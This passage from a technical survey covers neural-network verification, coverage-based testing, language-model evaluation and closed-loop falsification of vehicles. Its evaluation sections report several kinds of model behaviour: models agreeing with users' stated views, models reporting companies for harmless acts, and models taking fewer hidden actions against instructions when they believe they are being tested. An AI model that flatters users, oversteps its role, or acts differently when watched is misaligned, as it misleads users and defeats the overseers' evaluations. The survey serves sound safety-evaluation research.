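As y goes from 0 to 1, w rises to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so w never exceeds 0.5. To prove this, the tool needs a line below the ReLU, because the ReLU is subtracted. Any line s·(y − 0.5) with a slope s between 0 and 1 is valid. The bound is w ≤ y with s = 0 and w ≤ 1 − y with s = 1, and both allow values up to 1. With s = 0.5, the terms in y cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5. The α in the tool's name refers to slopes like s, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent, a method closely related to the one used to train networks.

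If the best bounds don't settle whether the property holds, the tool branches. It can do this by cutting an input's range in half. In the two-neuron example, halving the ranges of both inputs gives four smaller squares, and even the interval calculation shows that y is at most 1 in each of them. This works well for ACAS Xu's five inputs. But an image has thousands of inputs, and halving each range once would create far too many regions to check, so for images the tool usually splits on whether a neuron's ReLU passes its input on or returns 0. The β refers to a way of including each branch's conditions when computing its bounds.

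A graphics processor can calculate the bounds for many branches at the same time. Other tools use variations of this method. NeuralSAT, for instance, applies a technique from SAT solvers that uses each contradiction to avoid similar branches later.

### What the best tools can prove

The annual VNN-COMP contest, which began in 2020, gives each team similarly priced cloud computers and a set of networks with properties to prove or refute. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2025, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues:

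| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its queries allow only one pixel to change, so the values of most of its neurons can barely vary. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but every pixel can change and their activation functions are more complicated.

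The shares of queries solved also depend on how the organisers and participants choose the queries. The transformer benchmark leaves out images for which a simple calculation proves robustness or a standard attack finds a counterexample. Including them would raise the solved share without any improvement in the tools.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 queries in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which tries a standard attack and then calculates bounds without branching, solved 46%, so more elaborate methods matter for about half of the queries.

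The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded". The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

### Wrong proofs

That clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because organisers seldom know the correct answer in advance and usually detect a wrong proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

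In 2025 a tool called NNV reported that the property held for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the tools contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. The organisers first scored the contest by rerunning each counterexample and requiring it to violate the property exactly, and NNV came first on this benchmark. When they scored it again with a tolerance of one millionth, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score fell to zero. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of these results.

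Every query in another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is almost certainly wrong. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of 50 queries, and a tool called CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the benchmark, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of its soundness than the false proofs are of flaws in the other two tools.

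Verifiers still gave wrong answers in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, counting missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. A new tool had the most, 955, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. An engineer preparing a safety case could run several verifiers and compare their answers, but tools that share a method or a mistaken assumption may give the same wrong answer.

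### Real numbers and floating point

Nearly all these verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of additions, which may differ between processors.

Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). With real numbers, a larger x always gives a larger result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A correct proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases therefore does not hold for the program. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can search systematically for such mismatches. They found adversarial images for networks that a verifier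 had declared robust at those images.

Rounding also makes counterexamples ambiguous. The 2025 organisers found inputs that violated a property on one computer but satisfied it on another. In 2026 they required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted input region, and they calculated its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

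Tools such as CBMC can account for rounding because they verify the program that runs the network and model every bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3% and none for the rest, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them the source code of mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent barely helped. Because these verifiers fail on most networks, engineers who want to verify useful ones still have to use tools that ignore rounding.

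As a compromise, some tools widen their bounds to allow for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on a CPU. This is enough if the bounds leave a margin, but not if the property only just holds.

Another remedy for bugs in the verifier is to have it output a proof that can be checked. For the two-neuron network, the proof would consist of the two cases and a short calculation for each. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the calculation adds x₁ ≤ 1 to −x₂ ≤ 0 and gets y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. A small, separate program can check with exact arithmetic that the cases cover all inputs and that each sum is right. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that produces such proofs, and the VNN-COMP organisers want to require them eventually. Users would then no longer have to trust the verifier, but they would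 still have to assume that the deployed network behaves like the one with real numbers.

### Specifying a pedestrian

None of these tools can prove that a car's camera system recognises pedestrians. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, since these typically have no mathematical definition.

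Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. The proof covers that photograph and its close neighbours, so it is like a very thorough test of one example. It gives no information about photographs outside that region, and if the label is wrong, the proof guarantees that the network makes the same mistake throughout the region. The permitted changes are also artificial. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts small independent changes to each pixel with rain, fog and altered objects, which change an image far more but in a structured way.

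One response is to define image changes by their cause, such as camera movement. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries in 2025. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark also converts them into a separate range of values for each pixel, and these ranges allow images that no camera movement could produce.

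Researchers can allow larger changes by placing a second network, an image generator, in front of the one they want to verify. In one benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits by a variable amount. In another, LinearizeNN, it produces the view from an aircraft moving along a taxiway, given its distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, each with a limited range, so a verifier can cover every image the generator produces from them. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 LinearizeNN queries and all 72 slanted-digit queries.

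The generator then becomes part of the trusted base. A proof about its images applies to a real camera only if the generator can produce everything the camera might see, including conditions absent from its training data. Proving that would require a definition of realistic images, so the original difficulty remains.

Engineers can also restrict proof to components whose inputs already have a clear meaning, such as ACAS Xu's distances and speeds. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. One type of property specifies how the estimate should change when certain readings shift in one direction, and an engineer can state it without labelling any data. Five of the seven tools in the 2025 contest, besides α,β-CROWN, settled all 62 of these queries. Such proofs don't cover the perception system, which is left to other methods.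 They also don't show that good advice keeps two aircraft apart, because that depends on how the aircraft move and requires analysing the whole closed loop.

### Transformers

The contest included sentence classifiers meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and a small network classifies the result. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing all their lists of numbers. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

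Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks. A transformer's attention mechanism computes the weight of each part of the input by multiplying pairs of values that both depend on that input, so choosing a case for every neuron no longer reduces the problem to linear equations. Simple bounds also lose information quickly. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, multiplying the interval by itself gives a range from −1 to 1, although z² is never negative.

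Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published the first method for bounding the outputs of transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They tested it on small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, while the internal representations of one or two words varied. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. These models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so proving that their answers are stable is of limited relevance to useful products. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen aim to extend bound calculations to large GPT models.

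In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues set out to prove how often a transformer is right over all its possible inputs, using much less computation than running it on each one. Their models read a short list of numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. A computer can try them all, but with twenty numbers there would be more than 10³⁶, which is too many to try.

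Understanding how the model works lets a proof avoid checking every list. The model's attention mechanism gives the most weight to the largest number, and the rest of the model copies the number with the most weight. A proof can check these two steps separately. For each possible largest number, it calculates the most weight the smaller numbers could take away, then checks whether the copying step would still produce the right answer. The number of cases grows much more slowly than the number of lists.

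The researchers tried 102 versions of this proof on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, and proofs based on a more faithful account of the model guaranteed higher accuracy. The main obstacle was noise, meaning parts of a trained model that do nothing anyone can describe. Their effects may mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case for each part. These allowances add up, and a larger model has many more such parts. The result also differs from a safety property, because a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows 5% of inputs to fail and doesn't identify them.

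In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to small non-transformer networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They also tried to build proofs from earlier researchers' explanations of how such networks work, but these were too incomplete to give any useful guarantee.

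## Generating tests for neural networks and language models, from 2017

Proving that a network recognises pedestrians requires a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, but engineers can test the network without one. Code coverage does little to help them choose tests, because a network runs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) reported in *DeepXplore* that for most of the networks they tested, one random input executed all the code. They proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the lines of code they execute.

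### Neuron coverage

Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

coverage(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

The two-neuron network from the previous section computes p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and outputs y = p + q. With t = 0, the input (0.5, 0) activates p but not q, so coverage is 50%. Adding a second test, (0, 0.5), activates q and brings coverage to 100%. If y must never exceed 0.9, both tests pass, because y is 0.5 for both. The input (1, 0) gives y = 1, which violates the requirement, but a tester who stopped at full coverage would never try it.

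### Networks that disagree

DeepXplore also needed an oracle. Pei and colleagues took three networks trained for the same task and looked for inputs on which they disagreed. The search starts from an image that all three classify the same way, for instance as a car, and changes it in small steps to increase

F₁(x) + F₂(x) − λ₁F₃(x) + λ₂f(x).

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the three networks' confidence that the image shows a car, and f is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. At each step, the tool calculates how each pixel affects this sum and adjusts the pixels accordingly, until one network gives a different answer from the others. To keep the images realistic, the researchers allowed only certain changes, such as darkening the whole image or adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

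In one case, darkening a photograph of a road made a steering network turn right, towards a guardrail, instead of left. Across 15 networks, the tool found about one disagreement per second on a laptop. Its tests had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

When the three networks label an image differently, at least one is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. Comparing them does not reveal a mistake that all three make, and the results of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes are likely.

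### Metamorphic tests

Testers don't need several networks if they check how one network's outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives sin(−0.7) = −sin(0.7). Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018) introduces the idea with the sine function before applying it to driving.

*DeepTest* (2017) tested three networks that had placed well in a public contest to steer a car from camera images. Blurring a photograph or adding fog shouldn't change the steering angle much. The test therefore requires that

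(driver's angle − network's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × E,

where the driver's angle is the one a human chose for the original scene and E is the network's mean squared error on unchanged images. With λ = 4, the network's error can be up to twice its typical size. A smaller λ raises more false alarms, and a larger one misses more faults.

The relation also holds only for changes that don't alter the correct answer. DeepTest rotated images by up to 30 degrees and enlarged them by a factor of up to six. The driver's original steering angle may no longer be correct after changes that large, so a failed test could be due to an error in the oracle.

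DeepTest used neuron coverage to choose combinations of changes, assuming that inputs with similar coverage produce similar behaviour. Its own measurements only partly supported this assumption. The correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for one network but about −0.1 for the other two.

### MC/DC and concolic testing for networks

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC, the criterion for critical aircraft software. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A pair of tests covers one condition and the decision if both change sign between the tests while the other conditions keep theirs. Part of their example network looks like this:

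- a = 4x₁ + x₂, b = −2x₂, c = x₂ − x₁
- d = 2·ReLU(a) − 7·ReLU(b) + ReLU(c)

| Input | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Zero counts as positive, so among the conditions only a changes sign. Since d changes sign too, these tests cover the pair (a, d), which should be evidence that a affects d independently. But d became negative because b rose from 0 to 2, which didn't change b's sign. If a alone had changed, d would have been 0, which still counts as positive. In ordinary MC/DC the other conditions are true or false and keep exactly the same values, but here they only have to keep the same signs. The researchers defined three other criteria. Some of them count changes in value, but then a developer has to decide how large a change matters.

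*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepConcolic, a tool that generates tests for criteria like these. It writes each coverage target as a logical formula, such as "some input makes this neuron's sum positive". It then runs the existing tests to find the one closest to the target. That test determines which case applies to each ReLU. The tool fixes those cases, which leaves only linear equations, so a solver can quickly find a nearby input that reaches the target. A separate oracle looks for pairs of very similar inputs that receive different labels.

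If the only test of the two-neuron network is (0.5, 0.2), q stays inactive. The smallest change that activates q moves both inputs by just over 0.15, to about (0.35, 0.35). The new test covers q, but q and y are almost zero, so it doesn't show what happens when q is large. The model checker's short tests of the flight guidance system had the same weakness. According to a survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), concolic testing of networks is limited by its focus on the activation of individual neurons.

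### Why a neuron is not a branch

Programmers write branches to treat some cases differently. The limiter has a line for mode 998, for example, and a test that never runs this line cannot reveal what it does. But nobody decided what should happen when a particular neuron's output passes 0.2, and the network's behaviour may not change there at all. A ReLU does switch from one linear rule to another at zero, but its output changes continuously there.

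The coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) scaled each neuron's output to between 0 and 1 and ran 100 images through a 56-layer classifier. The images covered 95% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 27% at 0.2 and 1.3% at 0.75. Low thresholds make high coverage trivial to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron.

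Even if each neuron detected one recognisable thing, covering each neuron separately would miss combinations. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single photograph with both activates both neurons, so coverage is full even though the tester has never tried a stop sign on an empty road. In practice, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars.

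*DeepGauge* (2018) offered finer targets. It records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides that range into k sections and requires tests that produce an output in every section. It also counts outputs that fall outside the range. If p ranges from 0 to 1 in the two-neuron network and k is 10, one test must put p between 0.9 and 1, and that test exposes the violation. This works because p alone determines the output there, but in a large network the output depends on thousands of neurons at once.

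### Evidence against neuron coverage

Early studies supported such criteria by showing that coverage rose when testers added adversarial examples. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported a preliminary study that found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space these criteria define, where natural images were very sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples would therefore find them whether or not it raised coverage. They concluded that the search, rather than the coverage, probably explained the faults found.

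Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the connection directly. They took two standard methods of creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more even activation across neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, which classified digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a suite, in 64 comparisons for each:

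| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread | 3 | 21 |

The third result occurs because some digits activate more neurons than others, and 8 activates the most. The easiest way to raise coverage is therefore to alter images of other digits so that the network classifies them as 8. In one suite that began with equal numbers of each digit, the network labelled 45% of the images as 8 after coverage rose by about 40%.

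The first result is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because the added term competes with the attack. Strengthening the term would tend to weaken the attack even if coverage were a good measure. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% with the term at its strongest. The experiment shows that pursuing coverage can harm a test suite, but not that coverage is useless for choosing among tests collected for other reasons, a distinction that also mattered for code coverage.

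Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined tests from DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answer. No driver could steer from a white image, so failing these tests is not evidence of how well a network drives.

### Newer criteria

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted much of this criticism and tried to repair neuron coverage. Their criterion, NLC, has no threshold. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary across the tests, and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m². They found NLC promising for discovering wrong predictions.

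Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage measure because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the outputs 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests count, but 100 if they come last, because the tool ignores them.

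Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, and for one network the lowest NLC score was 10.42% below the highest. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on the score. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Two of the critics had helped develop a rival measure, surprise coverage, which rewards inputs whose activations differ from those in training, but their calculations don't depend on that involvement.

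They recommend judging every criterion by how well it predicts whether tests will find faults, including real mistakes by developers, such as a wrong training setting, but they note that no comprehensive collection of real faults in networks exists yet. They also show that assumptions can't replace such a collection. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that ordinary test images should rank above slightly altered ones that the network still classified the same way, but on 101 deliberately damaged networks, the altered images exposed 46 and the ordinary ones 44.

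### Generate, run, judge

Language models make choosing tests even harder. Their input can be any text, and a good answer may take many forms. They also usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. This violates even Gaudel's minimal assumption that a program behaves like a mathematical function.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had a language model write the tests. Many were statements that the tested model had to agree or disagree with, or questions with a fixed set of answers. A second model filtered out unsuitable ones, and people checked a sample. This produced 154 sets of tests, on subjects from political opinions to willingness to be shut down.

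One set of generated questions worked like a metamorphic test. Each question began with an invented user describing their views, which should not affect the right answer. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language model research. Multiple-choice tests like these are easy to score, but a model's answer to a question about being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown.

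Later tools test behaviour in whole conversations. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, works in a loop:

1. **Generate.** A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant that discovers fraud at the company where it works. A model called the auditor turns this into messages, documents and simulated software tools.
2. **Run.** The auditor converses with the model under test. It can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, much as a fuzzer returns to a promising input.
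3. **Judge.** Another model reads the conversation and scores it for qualities such as deception or flattery. Researchers then read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

In a first trial, Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Some models tried to report their company for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted more to the form of the story than to any actual harm. Petri is a falsification tool whose auditor adapts its approach to get bad behaviour, so the share of conversations that go wrong doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour.

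Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures one chosen behaviour across many generated scenarios. To validate it, the developers gave ten models an odd habit and compared each with a normal model. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, a manual check found that the normal model had the habit to a similar degree.

### When the judge is wrong

Bloom's developers also compared judges' scores with human scores on 40 conversations, and the best judge had a correlation of 0.86. That is good enough for ranking models, but it doesn't give the judge's error rate, and even a small error rate matters a great deal when failures are rare.

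Suppose that a share r of conversations contains a real violation, and that the judge flags a share s of those and a share f of the harmless ones. The share it flags is then

r·s + (1 − r)·f.

Suppose the true violation rate r is 0.1%, and the judge flags 90% of violations (s) and 1% of other conversations (f). Out of 100,000 conversations, it correctly flags 90, misses 10 and wrongly flags 999. About 92% of its flags are false, and the flagged share is about eleven times the true rate. A tester who knows s and f can correct the estimate, but measuring them requires people to label many conversations, including some of the rare violations. The correction also fails if the judge makes different mistakes on a new model. For example, if the same developer built the judge and the tested model, both may treat the same bad answer as acceptable.

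### Models that recognise a test

A conventional program usually behaves differently under test only if someone wrote it to, but a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training data. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

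*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models act differently when they believe they are being tested. The models write out their reasoning before acting, and this reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The models took fewer hidden actions against their instructions when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more when they altered it to weaken the belief. This is direct evidence that test results can make a model look safer than it is.

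Testers have responded by making their scenarios more realistic. The second version of Petri, from January 2026, added 70 scenarios and a filter that checks whether the auditor's messages seem realistic. This reduced how often models remarked that they were being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Estimating rare failures

A model that answers millions of people will eventually produce outputs too rare for a practical random test to find. Two recent methods are intended to estimate how often such outputs occur, using far fewer runs than the 3/n rule requires.

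Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a small model would produce one particular word or symbol next when its inputs were drawn at random from a specified distribution. One of their methods was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce that output and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

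In the speed limiter example, suppose half the tests use mode 998 and the rest use a random mode. About a quarter of all tests then fail, because half of the possible speeds are above 120. But these tests use mode 998 about 2³¹ times as often as purely random ones would, so the correction counts each failure as 1/2³¹ of a failure. The estimated failure rate is then a quarter of 1/2³¹, or one in 8.6 billion, which matches the true rate. A few dozen tests are enough for a fair estimate, provided the tester knows which mode to try.

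To find a rare failure in a language model, a search has to find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need such an input. It records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates what share of that distribution would produce the rare output.

The experiments used models with one, two or four layers, and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and the researchers obtained the true probabilities from about four billion runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat plain random testing. But importance sampling works only if a search can find failing inputs, which it can't if the trigger resembles a password or a cryptographic hash. The other approach, which fits a distribution to recorded values,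 works only if the fit remains accurate far beyond those values. Both also need an exact description of the inputs, which nobody has for the text users will type.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started instead from a sample of realistic prompts. For each prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour was one specific response, they could calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the response never appeared. They then looked at how the highest p grows with the number of prompts.

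Extreme value theory suggests that if the scores −log(−log p), where p is the probability that a prompt elicits the behaviour, have an upper tail that shrinks exponentially, then the worst score among n prompts rises linearly with log n. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻¹² and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves the exponent, so the worst of 10,000 should have p = 10⁻³ and the worst of 100,000 about 3%. A behaviour that a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss becomes likely once enough people use the model.

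Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several unwanted behaviours across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, which is no longer true if a new kind of user arrives or a trick spreads online after release. It also assumes that the straight line continues, which can fail because of a small group of prompts unlike any in the sample.

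### What a passed suite supports

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independently generated conversations and the judge flags none. If the judge catches 90% of violations, the 3/n rule puts the violation rate below 3 in 9,000, or one in 3,000, with 95% confidence. At that limit, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 33,000 violations daily.

Even that bound applies to real use only if the generated conversations resemble real ones, the judge is as accurate on this model as on the labelled examples, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Gaudel's advice to present such hypotheses together with the tests is useful here because people can check some of them. They can read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed, or compare the generated scenarios with real ones that users have agreed to share. The third hypothesis is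 the hardest to check, because a model that recognises the check may behave as it does in tests.

A coverage figure can't replace these hypotheses. *Science of Safe AI* lists the lack of adequate coverage metrics among the limits of testing AI systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that neural coverage, like accuracy and varied inputs, provides limited evidence that a whole system is safe. For vehicles and robots, they recommend placing a learned model among components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. One such component is a monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified controller when something goes wrong.

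## Learned components inside vehicles and aircraft, from 2017

An engineer can easily require that a car never comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Zheng and colleagues point out that requirements such as avoiding collisions refer to objects, positions and times, which are properties of the whole system and its surroundings. These requirements are easy to check in a simulator, because it places every object and can compute the true distances. This gives testers an oracle without labelling any images.

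Testing the whole system also separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. A network may miss a parked car in one camera frame and find it in the next, long before the car needs to brake. But small steering errors in the same direction can add up and take a car off the road. Testers therefore run the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the vehicle and the movement changes the next camera image. Engineers call the physical part of the loop the plant, which here is the vehicle.

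### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification works better if the search can tell which passing runs came close to failing. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it comes with a suitable measure. Every run gets a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The main rules are:

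- "x exceeds c" scores x − c at each moment.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's score.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores.
- "Always A" takes A's lowest score over the whole run.
- "Eventually A" takes its highest.

Suppose the requirement is that the distance always exceeds 2 m. In three simulated runs, a car starts braking 25 m from a stopped truck and slows by 3 m/s every second:

| Starting speed | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Score |
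|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 16.5 m | 11 m | 8.5 m | 8.3 m | 6.3 |
| 11 m/s | 25 m | 15.5 m | 9 m | 5.5 m | 4.8 m | 2.8 |
| 12 m/s | 25 m | 14.5 m | 7 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 m | −1.0 |

The first two runs pass, but the second has a lower score, so an optimiser tries higher speeds and finds the violation. In tests of real systems, the optimiser adjusts many quantities at once, such as the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

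When a requirement joins a distance and a speed with "and", computing its score means comparing metres with metres per second, so an engineer has to put them on a common scale. A simulation that records the distance once a second can also miss a closer approach between recordings.

### Emergency braking with a camera

This search is difficult because there are so many possible camera images. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoided searching most of them by leaving images out of the search at first. Their simulated car used radar to measure distances up to 30 m and a camera with an image classifier to warn of obstacles farther away.

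The researchers worked out which starting speeds and distances lead to a collision if the classifier is always right, and then which do if it is always wrong. The classifier's answers determine the outcome only for starting conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. The researchers called these conditions the region of uncertainty and generated pictures only for that region, varying a parked car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the scene.

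AlexNet, an image classifier, often missed cars in the middle of the road. In one such case, the simulated car started 40 m away at 25 mph and crashed, with a score of −24.6. When it started 45 m away at the same speed, it stopped in time despite a misclassification. In another crash scenario, AlexNet recognised the parked car once it was moved to the side of the road, and the score rose from −23.9 to 9.1. A second classifier, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the radar covers that range.

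In a second simulator, the researchers trained a network to recognise cows on the road. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified pictures they then generated led to a collision with the cow. Both systems are simple models, so the results give no failure rate for real cars. They show why accuracy is a poor measure of safety, since the same kind of mistake that is harmless at 45 m can be fatal at 40 m.

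### VerifAI and a taxiing aircraft

The search above varied three features of a scene. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of search into a general toolkit. A tester describes a family of scenes in a language called Scenic, for instance "a car 5 to 8 metres behind another". The toolkit picks scenes from that family, simulates them and uses the robustness scores to choose the next ones.

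In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when that distance fell below 15 m. The toolkit could vary positions, speeds and the broken-down vehicle's colour. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

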